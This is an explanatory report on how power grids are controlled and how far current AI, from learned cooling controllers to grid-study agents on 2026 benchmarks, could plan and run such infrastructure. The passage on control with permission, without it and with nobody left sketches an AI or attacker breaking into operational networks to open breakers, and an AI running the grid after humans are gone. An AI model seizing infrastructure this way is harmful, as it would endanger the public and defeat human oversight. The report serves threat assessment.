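# What level of AI capability would be needed to plan and control critical infrastructure autonomously

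## What would it mean for an AI to run critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, fuel, transport and communications. Machines already run much of it. Automatic devices cut off a damaged power line before anyone in a control room knows about it, and software updates how much each power station should generate every few minutes. People do most of the rest, including judging situations the software does not cover, approving plans, and repairing and building equipment.

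An AI system that ran critical infrastructure would take over some or all of the work that people now do to run it. The capability it would need depends on which parts of that work it took over, whether the owners had agreed, and whether people were still there to do the physical work. The power grid is a good example to study because its operators document it in detail and most other infrastructure depends on it.

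### How people and machines run a power grid

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. Frequency, the rate at which alternating current completes its cycles, shows whether they are keeping up. In North America it is normally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, compares each interconnected grid to one large machine that all the generators turn together. The machine slows when demand exceeds supply, which lowers the frequency, and speeds up when supply exceeds demand.

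Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe grid operation as a hierarchy of decisions on different timescales, in which each slower decision limits the faster ones. A dispatcher at noon can call only on power stations that are ready to run. Which stations are ready depends on the previous day's schedule, which could include only existing stations.

| Timescale | Task | Who or what decides | What moves |
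|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Isolating a fault | Protective relay, using limits that engineers set beforehand | Circuit breaker |
| Seconds | Stopping a change in frequency | Governor on each generator | Valve or gate that feeds the turbine |
| Minutes | Restoring frequency, then dispatch | Control-centre software and dispatchers | The same valves and gates, through new output targets |
| Next day | Scheduling | Market software, then engineers and dispatchers | Power stations starting up or shutting down |
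| Months | Maintenance | Equipment owners and the grid operator | Repair crews, vehicles and tools |
| Years to decades | Construction | Utilities, developers, regulators and grid operators | Construction crews and heavy machinery |

A fault is an unintended path for current, for example through a fallen tree to the ground. In one common design, a relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. If the two differ, some current is escaping through a fault, and the relay signals large switches called circuit breakers to open. According to *Relays* (2025), a training course from PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, the main relays work in about one cycle, or roughly 17 milliseconds. This happens without a human operator, who could not react in time.

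Losing a large generator sets off a slower sequence. The other generators are heavy spinning machines, and their momentum slows the fall in frequency for the first few seconds. Their governors, which NERC likens to cruise control in a car, then feed more steam or water to the turbines. If frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers. PJM requires its member companies to be able to drop 25 to 30% of their peak load this way, in steps of 5 or 10%.

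These measures stop frequency from falling but don't return it to 60 hertz. Software called automatic generation control does that over the next one to ten minutes. It calculates how far its area is out of balance and signals generators to raise or lower their output, while dispatchers make further adjustments by hand. NERC's *Operating Reserve Management* defines a recovery period of 15 minutes after a sudden loss of generation, followed by up to 90 minutes to rebuild the reserves.

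Dispatch sets how much each power station should produce, at the lowest cost the network allows. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Baizman, 2019) describes PJM's software for this, which ran automatically every three minutes, or when a dispatcher started it by hand, and calculated targets for ten minutes ahead. PJM sends the targets every five minutes to the generating companies' operations centres, which pass them on to the plants. PJM's dispatchers therefore instruct other companies rather than operate the plants themselves, and a company that ignores an instruction may face a financial penalty.

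Most of a dispatcher's options are set the day before. Generators offer power at a price, utilities bid for it, and PJM accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until they cover the forecast demand. Its reliability engineers and dispatchers then check whether the chosen plants will be enough and schedule more if needed.

Over months, owners take lines, transformers and generators out of service for inspection and repair, and the grid operator has to coordinate these outages so that the remaining equipment can carry the load. PJM lists some ordinary causes of trouble, such as mice that chew through control wires, thieves who take copper, and technicians who leave a test link open so that a relay cannot trip its breaker. An engineer might correct a wrong relay setting remotely, but someone has to go to the substation to repair a chewed wire.

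Construction is even slower. Researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio say that building transmission lines and generators and getting power plants approved takes years to decades. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a median of about five years between a developer's request to connect a project and the start of commercial operation.

Fixed rules therefore handle the fastest work, and the slowest work involves whole institutions. An AI that took over a control room would have little reason to replace the existing relays and governors. Its own work would begin at the timescale of minutes, where dispatchers now use their judgement.

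### From a command to a breaker and back

These decisions reach the physical world through operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and moves physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic unit of OT as a loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, turns the controller's command into a physical change. Operators watch many such loops across a plant or grid, and send commands to them, through software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

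Suppose an operator wants to take a line out of service so that a crew can work on it. The operator selects a breaker on the screen and orders it to open. A control server sends the order over fibre, radio or a telephone line to a local controller at the substation, called a remote terminal unit. The controller switches current from the substation's battery into a coil on the breaker. The coil releases the mechanism, which separates the contacts and cuts power to the line.

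After the command, the breaker's status changes to open and instruments on the line read zero current. The operator can't see that the command worked until the control server next polls the remote terminal unit, which reports both. Most SCADA systems poll every two to six seconds, according to NERC.

Readings from a power grid sometimes contradict each other. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US national laboratory, gives the example of a line that appears to carry 58 megawatts although the breakers connecting it both show as open. Either a measurement is wrong or the computer's model of the network is out of date. Control centres use a calculation called state estimation to work out the condition of the grid from such partial and noisy data. It typically takes less than a minute and solves around 99.9% of cases, partly because engineers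 keep correcting the model. An AI operator would depend on the same imperfect estimates and would need to recognise when they are unreliable.

Equipment in the field can also block a command. After a fault in a large transformer, a lockout relay prevents the breakers around it from closing again. PJM teaches its operators that someone must reset this relay by hand, and that qualified people should generally inspect the transformer before anyone tries to re-energise it. An AI with full access to the control room's systems still could not return the transformer to service unless a person or robot went to the panel to reset the relay.

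A water system has the same layers. A local controller starts a pump when the level in a tank drops, operators choose tank levels and pumping schedules over hours, crews repair pumps and mains over months, and utilities replace pipes and build treatment plants over decades. NIST lists water distribution and wastewater collection among the standard uses of SCADA, and NERC explains the grid by comparing it to a water utility, with tank level standing for frequency. The main difference is that a full tank gives a water operator time that a grid operator does not have. Water systems also need electricity to pump and treat water, so a long blackout disrupts water service too.

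### Control with permission, without it, and with nobody left

The phrase "an AI runs the grid" can describe three quite different situations.

Under delegated control, the owner of the infrastructure has given control to the AI system but still supplies the screens, the procedures and the authority to issue commands, and keeps crews on call and engineers who can take over again. The AI must supply the judgement. According to Choi and colleagues, a control-room operator making a decision collects measurements, works out whether they are normal, considers what will happen if an abnormal condition lasts, finds the right procedure, compares options by simulation, agrees on one with colleagues, issues the instruction and checks the result. They note that human operators have historically had sole responsibility for such decisions.

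An AI running critical infrastructure would have to handle emergencies as well as normal days. Choi and colleagues estimate that operators can receive more than 100,000 alarms a day in an emergency like the Texas winter storm of 2021, compared with about 1,000 normally. The AI would therefore have to be very reliable, including in rare conditions. The infrastructure's owner would also have to trust it with control, and AI has not yet earned that trust. CSIS reports that grid operators are sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and prefer to use it as an adviser.

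Unauthorised control is control that an AI system, or a person using one, takes without the owner's permission. The AI has to find a way in, move from the office network to the operational one, and understand an unfamiliar plant without help from its staff. NIST recommends obstacles at each stage, including separate passwords for the two networks and gateways that let data flow in only one direction. It also advises owners to leave the physical keys on local controllers in the "Run" position except when someone is reprogramming them. If the intruder gets in, the owner's staff can resist by cutting connections and, where the plant allows it, switching to manual operation.

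However, an intruder that only wants to cause damage can skip most of an operator's work. Opening breakers at a bad moment does not require forecasting demand or planning repairs. An AI that is much too unreliable for any utility to use could still cause a blackout, because an attacker may be able to fail many times and try again. The abilities needed for delegated and unauthorised control therefore do not lie on a single scale.

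If no people were left, the AI would need little skill at breaking in, because nobody would resist it. But it would have to operate and maintain the grid without human help, obtain fuel and spare parts, and eventually replace every transformer and turbine, along with the factories that make them. A mistake that a repair crew would fix today might be permanent. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that, with their machines and robots, could maintain and copy themselves if every human died.

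### Ability, access and physical work

To run critical infrastructure, an AI would need the cognitive ability to understand the system and plan for it, access to the actuators, and enough machines or people to do the physical work. Access means a working connection and the authority or stolen credentials to use it. Arguments about AI and infrastructure often conflate these three requirements.

Understanding a system, having access to its controls, and being able to repair it physically can each exist without the others. A protective relay can open a breaker but has almost no intelligence. A retired dispatcher may understand the grid better than anyone on shift but have no access to its switches. After an ice storm, a control room may have expert staff and working SCADA, but the power will stay off until crews repair the lines. So we can't infer from an AI's high score on an engineering exam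 that it could reach a breaker, or from a break-in at a utility that the intruder could keep the system running.

Access to the grid's controls is also spread across many control rooms. Choi and colleagues count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States, which handle data from hundreds of thousands of substations. Power stations and local distribution networks have their own control rooms. A utility can hand over control of only the equipment it owns or directs.

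The strongest reason to put cognitive ability first is that it can help an AI obtain the rest. A sufficiently capable AI might gain access by discovering software flaws, and might get physical work done by persuading or paying people, or by designing better robots. How much cognitive ability helps depends on what causes the delays. CSIS blames part of the five-year wait for new power projects on complex modelling and manual assessments, which better software could shorten. Software could not similarly speed up pouring foundations or stringing cable, at least not without many more machines on site. Intelligence may reduce the amount of physical work needed by preventing mistakes and wasted trips, but it does not eliminate that work.

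### What "short of superintelligence" covers

A capability threshold can mean the level of ability at which an AI system could do a given thing, or the level at which a developer or regulator has said it will act. These levels may be far apart, since a developer might choose to act well before its model could disrupt a grid, to leave time for safeguards. A threshold also depends on the setting. The same AI might be able to take control of a utility with a poorly separated network but fail to take control of a better defended one.

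Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) fall short of that, as would an AI as good as a competent dispatcher or one equal to the best human engineers in every field. So would an AI that far surpasses people at some tasks, such as reading network logs, but is ordinary at others. Many copies of a human-level AI working together are a borderline case, because the group might do more work than any utility's staff even though no single copy is superintelligent. The group still falls short if expert human teams could match the quality of its work.

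People of ordinary professional ability run power grids now, with training and conventional software, so an AI would not need to be superintelligent to take over the work under delegated control. It would be enough to match those people at everything they do in the control room, including staying dependable in a crisis. This reasoning is weaker for unauthorised control, where the difficulty depends on how well the defenders respond. If no people were left, AI would also have to replace the millions of workers across many industries who keep a grid supplied and repaired. Their example suggests that human-level thinking could be enough there too, provided that there was enough of it and that machines could do the manual work.

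## How much of the control is already automatic?

Some of the software that controls a power grid applies a single formula that an engineer could work out on paper. Other software searches huge numbers of possible schedules, and a few industrial sites have used controllers that learned their behaviour from data. These examples show how much of an operator's job needs little intelligence and which parts people still do.

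### A formula that restores frequency

When a generator fails, the governors on the other generators respond first. A governor's main setting is its droop, the percentage change in frequency that would call for the generator's full output. NERC gives 5% as typical, which is 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid. A fall of 0.1 hertz therefore calls for a thirtieth of the generator's capacity, or 20 megawatts from a 600-megawatt plant. Each governor measures frequency at its own generator and needs no instructions from a control room.

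Automatic generation control then has to return frequency to 60 hertz. On a grid that many companies share, someone first has to establish which of them should make up the shortfall. Frequency cannot settle this, because it falls everywhere at once. Each company that balances an area of the grid therefore calculates its area control error (ACE):

ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

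Interchange is the net power flowing out of the area to its neighbours, so imports count as negative. B, the frequency bias, is an estimate of how strongly the area responds when frequency changes. Engineers write it as a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. NERC's full version also corrects for meter errors.

Suppose an area is trading no power with its neighbours when it loses a 1,000-megawatt generating unit. The interconnected grid as a whole responds with 1,000 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz that frequency falls, partly because generators produce more and partly because motors slow down and use less. Frequency therefore settles 0.1 hertz low, at 59.9 hertz. The area's own B is −100 megawatts per 0.1 hertz. If that estimate is right, the area supplies 100 megawatts of the response itself and its neighbours send the other 900. Its imports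 rise by 900 megawatts, so:

ACE = −900 − 10 × (−100) × (−0.1) = −900 − 100 = −1,000 MW

The result equals the size of the loss, although the formula uses no information about the failed unit. The area's software signals its generators to produce 1,000 megawatts more. As they do, frequency returns to 60 hertz, governors across the grid reduce their response, and the imports fall to zero.

A neighbouring area with a B of −200 megawatts per 0.1 hertz would be exporting 200 megawatts more than scheduled. Its ACE is 200 − 200, or zero, so its software leaves the extra output in place. Without the frequency term, the software would treat the extra exports as an error and cut generation while the grid was short of power.

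The software repeats the calculation at least every six seconds. B only approximates the area's true response, and NERC notes that early research found it safer to set B too large than too small. People also have to make sure some plants have spare capacity, since the software can't raise the output of a plant already running at its maximum.

### Finding the cheapest safe output

ACE takes no account of what electricity costs or whether a line is about to overload. Grid operators deal with both through a calculation called optimal power flow, which looks for the set of generator outputs with the lowest total cost that meets these conditions:

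- Total generation equals demand plus the energy lost in the lines.
- The flow on every line stays within that line's limit.
- Every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.

The second condition is the hard one to meet because electricity spreads over every available path according to the electrical properties of the lines, so a change at one power station alters flows across the network. The exact equations for these flows are nonlinear, but operators often replace them with a linear approximation, for which standard solvers can prove that they have found the cheapest solution.

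A hypothetical city needs 500 megawatts. A distant plant sells power at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a local plant charges $50. Two identical lines connect the distant plant to the city, and each can carry 300 megawatts. Ignoring losses, the distant plant could supply everything for $10,000 an hour, with 250 megawatts on each line. But operators must make sure that the grid would survive the failure of any single component. If one line tripped, the other would have to carry all 500 megawatts and would overload. The cheapest safe option takes 300 megawatts from the distant plant and 200 from the local one, at $16,000 an hour.

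MISO operates the grid across 15 central US states and Manitoba. According to *Wanted* (Behr, 2021), its software had to choose which of 6,726 generating plants would run in each hour of the next day, subject to roughly 15,000 restrictions on power flows. Whether a plant runs at all is a yes-or-no choice, which makes this problem harder than setting the output of plants that are already running. The calculation took around two hours, and a US national laboratory was developing software to cut that to 20 minutes or less.

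Nobody could solve this by hand, but the solver exercises very little judgement. Engineers give it the objective, the limits and a model of the network. If a crew has taken a line out of service and the model still includes it, the solver will find the cheapest solution as if that line were available.

### Learned control of cooling systems

Software can also learn from data how to control equipment. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. The best-documented industrial example is cooling at Google, which first used software to recommend actions and later let it control the cooling directly.

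DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the advisory system in 2016. It trained neural networks on temperatures, power use, pump speeds and other readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres. One group of networks predicted the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy used by its computers. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject recommendations that would break operating limits. DeepMind tested the system by switching its recommendations on and off at a live data centre, and reported that they reduced cooling energy by 40%.

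Operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the software would now control the equipment directly at several data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) lists fans and ventilation among the cooling equipment. Every five minutes, the software took new sensor readings, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the chosen action to the data centre.

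Google built eight safety mechanisms around the AI. The AI discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against limits that the operators had written. The local control system then checked them again. If the AI broke a limit, the plant switched smoothly to its ordinary rules, and operators could make the same switch at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, even though this reduced the savings.

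Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began and about 30% below after nine months. Comparing with the past is a fairly weak test, because other things at the sites may also have changed.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. DeepMind, Google and Trane, which makes building controls, tested a similar algorithm on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. A chiller plant cools water and circulates it through a building to absorb heat. The AI received 50 measurements and controlled 12 variables. Some switched equipment on or off, and the rest were setpoints, or targets for the local controllers, such as the chilled water temperature.

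At each step the AI generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 rules about permissible actions. It predicted the consequences of each, removed those likely to violate any of 24 limits on conditions in the plant, and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it chose a less certain option to gather new data. The building's control system could modify an action before passing it to the equipment.

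To measure savings fairly, the researchers alternated daily between the AI and Trane's existing rules. They discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Over three months at each site, the AI used 9% less energy at one and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the operating limits about as often as the rules did. Trane had already tuned its rules, so they were a stronger baseline than the rules in an average building.

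However, the AI saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because equipment running close to full capacity leaves fewer choices to optimise. This matters for power grids, where operators most need help when the system is under strain.

In the historical data, Trane's rules had kept many settings constant for months, so the neural networks could predict well without using those settings. Such a network is useless for control because it can't predict the effect of changing a setting. The researchers caught the problem by checking the networks' responses against what cooling engineers expected. Sensors also drifted out of calibration and heat exchangers gradually became dirty, so the relationships the AI had learned kept changing.

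### Competitions to run a simulated grid

Conventional optimisation is poor at choosing how to connect equipment within a power grid's substations, a task that learned controllers could take on. In a typical substation, each line, generator or group of customers can connect to either of two metal conductors called busbars. Operators can redirect power away from an overloaded line by moving some connections from one busbar to the other. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output can be expensive.

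The difficulty is the number of possible configurations. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this number. A substation with four lines, two generators and one group of customers has 2⁶ − 2³ − 1 = 55 useful configurations. Every additional line roughly doubles the total, and one substation in a larger test grid can have more than 65,000. No existing method can find the best configuration of a whole large grid in a reasonable time, so human operators mostly rely on configurations that worked before.

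The French grid operator RTE created a series of competitions, "Learning to Run a Power Network", to see whether AI could do better. The first, in 2019, used a simulated grid with 14 substations (*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, 2020). RTE ran the 2020 competition with several partners, and it attracted more than 300 participants (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, 2021).

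Contestants wrote agents that had to operate a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. Before each action, the agents could see the flow on every line, production and consumption at every point, and how long any line had been out of service. They could choose from more than 70,000 changes to the network's connections and adjust the output of generators. They could also simulate an action before taking it, as human operators do, but could not see future demand or failures.

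An agent failed as soon as any customers lost power. In one track of the competition, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track varied the share of renewable energy. Contestants chose how to reward their agents during training, and the winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, rewarded its agent for surviving longer. The organisers scored the agents separately on 24 test weeks. Doing nothing earned 0 points, completing a week earned 80, and the last 20 were for reducing energy losses, which no agent managed.

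Baidu's agent won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. Its designers cut the possible actions to 1,000 and trained a neural network to choose among them, partly by randomly varying the network and keeping the versions that performed best. Like all the leading agents, Baidu's agent contained rules written by people, such as doing nothing while every line was well below its limit. The agents from all of the top ten teams also simulated actions before taking them.

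Learning contributed less than Baidu's victory suggests. The runner-up in the renewables track used no machine learning. It chose from a fixed list of 200 sensible actions by simulating them, and scored 49 to Baidu's 51. In the track with the opponent, Baidu finished 12 points ahead of the next team, which had also trained its agent by reinforcement learning. A program similar to the renewables runner-up, also without learning, came fifth. Learning seems to have helped more when the agent had to plan several moves under attack.

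In the most impressive episode, set on a simulated December morning, the opponent disconnected a major line at 6 a.m. and demand kept rising until 10. Baidu's agent took 20 actions in four hours, some in coordinated sequences of three to five, and was the only agent to keep the grid running. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because people find it hard to analyse combinations of more than three actions. They are judging the difficulty of the moves, since no human operators played the same scenario.

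Later in the same scenario, the opponent disconnected another line and the agent failed. Marot and colleagues think a human could probably have dealt with that attack. They concluded that AI would be better as an assistant than in sole charge of a grid.

### Larger grids and unfamiliar conditions

In the opponent track of the 2020 competition, no agent completed nine of the weeks, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was highest. In the renewables track, all seven unfinished weeks had a high share of renewable energy. In some, the share was 32%, slightly above the 10 to 30% covered by the training data. Not every failure shows a lack of skill, because several of the scenarios appeared impossible with the actions available. Three of these began with so many overloads that an agent had no chance to prepare.

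Marchesini and colleagues built RL2Grid, with help from grid operators in France, Germany and Britain, to compare learning methods more systematically. Their agents had to keep a grid running for a month. Agents were rewarded for keeping it running and for spare capacity on the lines, and penalized for the cost of changing generators' output. The researchers tested three common algorithms alone and then with simple rules from human practice, such as restoring the original connections once an overload had passed. The table shows the average share of the month that the best version kept the grid running when agents chose from a short list of promising changes to the connections.

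| Simulated grid | Best algorithm alone | Best algorithm with human rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and unexpected line failures | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, line failures and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

With human rules, the best agent almost always completed the month on the smallest grid. On the larger grids, the best agents averaged less than nine days. Real networks run by RTE and similar companies can have hundreds or thousands of substations. But these results come from general-purpose algorithms with a strict limit on training time, so they don't show how well a system designed for the task could do.

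Marchesini and colleagues also tried to train an agent to respect safety limits by penalising it for each violation. The agent controlled even the 14-substation grid badly and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without the penalties. The researchers suspect that the extra limits made a good strategy too hard to learn. Training an agent to respect a safety limit therefore does not guarantee that it will, which is a reason to have separate software check each action, as Google did.

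Researchers are still developing better methods. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts ideas from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a system that combines reinforcement learning with a large language model. Better algorithms may well close much of the gap on larger simulated grids.

A grid controller depends on simulation for its training, because learning by trial and error on a live network could cause a blackout. It can practise on centuries of simulated operation, but it encounters only the problems that the simulator's designers included. The cooling AI could learn from the plant it controlled, where a poor choice usually just wasted some energy or left a room warm. It collected only about 300 data points a day, but those reflected real problems such as faulty sensors and ageing equipment.

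The competition gave every agent a complete picture of the grid, but real control rooms sometimes receive contradictory readings. An agent trained without false readings has had no reason to learn to detect them. A human dispatcher who saw conflicting readings might phone the substation to check.

Designers can try to detect when a controller faces conditions it can't handle. Luo and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same data and treated differences between their outputs as a sign of uncertainty. This works when unfamiliar conditions make the outputs differ, but all the networks could make the same mistake if a sensor drifted or the training data left something out.

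### Where learned systems act without approval

The clearest documented cases of learned controllers acting without approval are in cooling, but even there the evidence is limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the Trane results come from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source confirming it. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's. Google let the software operate its equipment, whichever label applies.

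Learned systems have a much smaller role in running power grids. In an International Energy Agency survey cited by CSIS, 70% of grid operators reported using AI to plan or manage their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Forecasts can influence a dispatcher's decisions, but they don't directly operate equipment such as breakers.

Product descriptions are a poor guide to how much control AI has. *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory (INL), rates how far suppliers have built AI into grid-control software. The top rating, "native", means that AI is part of the product's core functions. It does not indicate whether the AI can send commands without a person's approval, and the ratings rely on suppliers' claims that INL has not tested.

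Grid operators have good reasons to be cautious about AI. INL researchers Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) say in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that AI used for tasks with serious consequences, such as autonomous protection of equipment, may need a fallback system and provision for manual control. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) adds that human operators must be able to audit what a learned controller recommends. In 2021 the AI director of EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, told Behr that widespread adoption of AI for grid decisions was 5 to 15 years away, or between 2026 and 2036.

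A utility could automate more without a more intelligent AI. It could let a learned controller rearrange connections on part of its network, within limits that conventional software enforces, and hand control back to dispatchers when conditions go beyond what was tested. The cooling systems already work roughly this way. But dispatchers, or an AI that replaced them, would still have to recognise false readings, handle combinations of failures that nobody had simulated, and decide what to do when the usual procedures did not apply.

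## Can general AI agents do the work of a control room?

Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text, including power-engineering textbooks, grid rules and software manuals. These models can at least discuss problems that a controller's training on one simulated grid did not cover, so they might supply some of the judgement that narrow controllers lack. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a simulator, over many steps and chooses each step itself.

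In 2026 several researchers tested agents on the kinds of studies that grid engineers and dispatchers rely on. They used simulated networks, textbook problems and market data, and none put an agent in charge of a live grid.

### How a grid agent works

A grid agent's main tool is a power-flow simulator. Given what every plant produces and every customer uses, the simulator calculates the flow on each line and, in its full version, the voltage at each point. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, describe the work an agent has to do with it. The hypothetical city from the previous section, which needs 500 megawatts and has two 300-megawatt lines to a cheap distant plant, shows the steps:

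1. The agent reads the case, meaning the network, its limits and the planned output of each plant. The distant plant is due to supply all 500 megawatts.
2. It runs the simulator, which puts 250 megawatts on each line. Nothing is overloaded.
3. It removes each component in turn and runs the simulator again, which engineers call contingency analysis. With one line gone, the other carries 500 megawatts, far above its limit.
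4. It proposes a remedy, such as taking 200 megawatts from the local plant instead.
5. It repeats the tests on the new plan. After the loss of a line, the other now carries 300 megawatts, which is just acceptable. If the local plant fails, the two lines can bring in the full 500.
6. It writes a report and attaches a log of every simulation, so that an engineer can check the work.

Conventional software already does the calculations. The language model chooses which study to run, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can also take instructions in ordinary English and request missing information.

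Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that a language model should never calculate physical quantities itself. Under their rule, an agent reports a number only if a trusted program produced it and a separate check confirmed that it is within the grid's limits. If the check fails, the agent tries again a few times and then reports that it failed.

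An example in *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) shows why they want this rule. Grid-Mind is an agent that assesses whether a new power station or large customer can connect to a network. One of its eleven tools finds the largest connection a site can take by repeatedly testing the middle of a range and halving the range, so nine tests narrow 0 to 500 megawatts to a range about 1 megawatt wide. During development, the model DeepSeek-R1 skipped this tool and answered that a site could take about 127 megawatts, while the tool's answer was 3.9 megawatts.

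Shamseldein then added ordinary code that sends such questions straight to the tool, and a scanner that flags numbers in any answer given without a simulation. It is unclear how much these safeguards help, because in a small test of eight capacity questions, the models used the tool every time without them.

Other designs divide the work similarly. GridMind, a separate system despite its similar name, connects language models to programs for optimal power flow and contingency analysis. eGridGPT, which Choi and colleagues are developing, is closer to the work of a control room. If a simulation shows that a fault would spread, eGridGPT is meant to write a short program that tests whether changing plants' output or switching lines would stop it. It would try its proposals on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that receives live measurements, and the human operator would then decide.

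### Problems with a known answer

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 types of problem, including calculating short-circuit current, setting a relay, scheduling generators and locating a fault. A program recalculated the physics of each answer. An answer that broke any limit scored zero, however well the agent explained it, while a safe but expensive answer received partial credit.

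For each type of case, the agents attempted one published example and one newly generated example that they could not have seen in training. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, stayed within every limit in all 41 new cases and scored 99.5% on average. An agent from the software company Cursor scored 100%.

Cheaper models did worse. Four of them averaged between 66% and 93% on the published cases in one agent program, and between 44% and 85% in another, so the software around a model matters as well as the model. One model reported a short-circuit current a thousand times too small. Engineers use this current to choose circuit breakers, and a breaker chosen using the model's figure could not interrupt a real fault. Other models drained batteries below their permitted charge or wrongly judged whether a plant had met the rules for staying connected during a fault.

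These problems involve small networks with only a few buses (the points where lines, plants and customers connect), and the agents did not have to use professional grid software.

*An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) reports results on larger networks. It combines eight published problem sets into 519 tasks on networks of up to 9,241 buses. An agent fully passed a task only if its answer was correct and its log showed that it had run the right study on the right version of the network. The table gives overall scores, which include partial credit, and the number of full passes on the largest networks.

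| System | Overall score | Passes on the 109 tasks above 2,000 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio | 99.9% | 108 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 sol | 99.4% | 90 |
| Claude Code | 85.4% | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 sol without tools | 40.8% | 0 |

Grid Studio is the researchers' own product, so its narrow lead needs independent confirmation. Codex's score is more credible because they had no reason to inflate a competitor's result. Codex is a general coding agent with no special training for power grids, but it had the network as a file and could write and run its own programs. The same model without those tools scored below 41%, which supports the rule that software should do the arithmetic.

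Frontier agents can carry out most well-defined grid studies, although Codex failed about one in six tasks on the largest networks. Real planning models can have tens of thousands of buses. Most of the tasks told the agent what to study, whereas a dispatcher often has to work that out.

### Finding the worst failures and fixing them

Mylonas and colleagues gave their agents more choice about what to study. The agents had to find the pairs of simultaneous failures that would overload a network most severely. The network had 39 buses and a total of 46 lines and transformers, and there are 1,035 possible pairs of these lines and transformers. An agent could test only 80 pairs in the simulator before submitting a list of 20.

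A computer could easily test all 1,035 pairs, but the limit imitates the difficulty of a real grid. Choi and colleagues use a model of the western North American grid with 11,006 lines, which form about 60 million pairs, so an operator has to decide which ones to examine.

The researchers compared four language models with simple programs on eight versions of the network. The table shows some of the results.

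| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found | Severity of the worst pair found, relative to the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Test the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Combine three simple rankings | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Choose at random | 8% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 followed the procedure properly, using all 80 tests, never repeating one and always submitting a report. But it chose worse pairs to test than a one-line rule did, and its results varied widely between versions of the network. It could have followed the rule, because one of its tools ranked pairs by how heavily loaded the lines were. GPT-5.5 could not have known at the start that this ranking was the best one, but it could have tried a few pairs from each ranking and continued with the more successful ranking.

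The weaker models also made procedural mistakes. Mistral-Nemo stopped after 28 tests on average and repeated some of them. Command-R found several severe pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs, so a control room relying on it would usually not have learned of the danger.

None of the language models tried to fix the problems they found, although they had a tool for adjusting generators. A simple program that used the tool reduced the overloads by about 8%. In a different test, an agent that Rojas and colleagues built fully resolved 17 of 39 cases in which a failure had left the network outside its limits, and cut the total violations by about half.

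Agents can also find remedies that work but cost too much. Huang and colleagues asked their agent to choose new equipment so that a network could accept a large project. The agent cleared every overload both on its own and with an optimisation program, but its plans were 33 to 67% cheaper with the program. On a simulated Texas grid with 2,000 buses, the program cut the average cost from $513 million to $345 million.

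GPT-6.1 sol might do better than GPT-5.5 at finding dangerous pairs of failures, but Huang and colleagues' results don't show whether it does. Their version of the benchmark by Mylonas and colleagues tests single failures, which a program can check one after another.

### Work with market data and rulebooks

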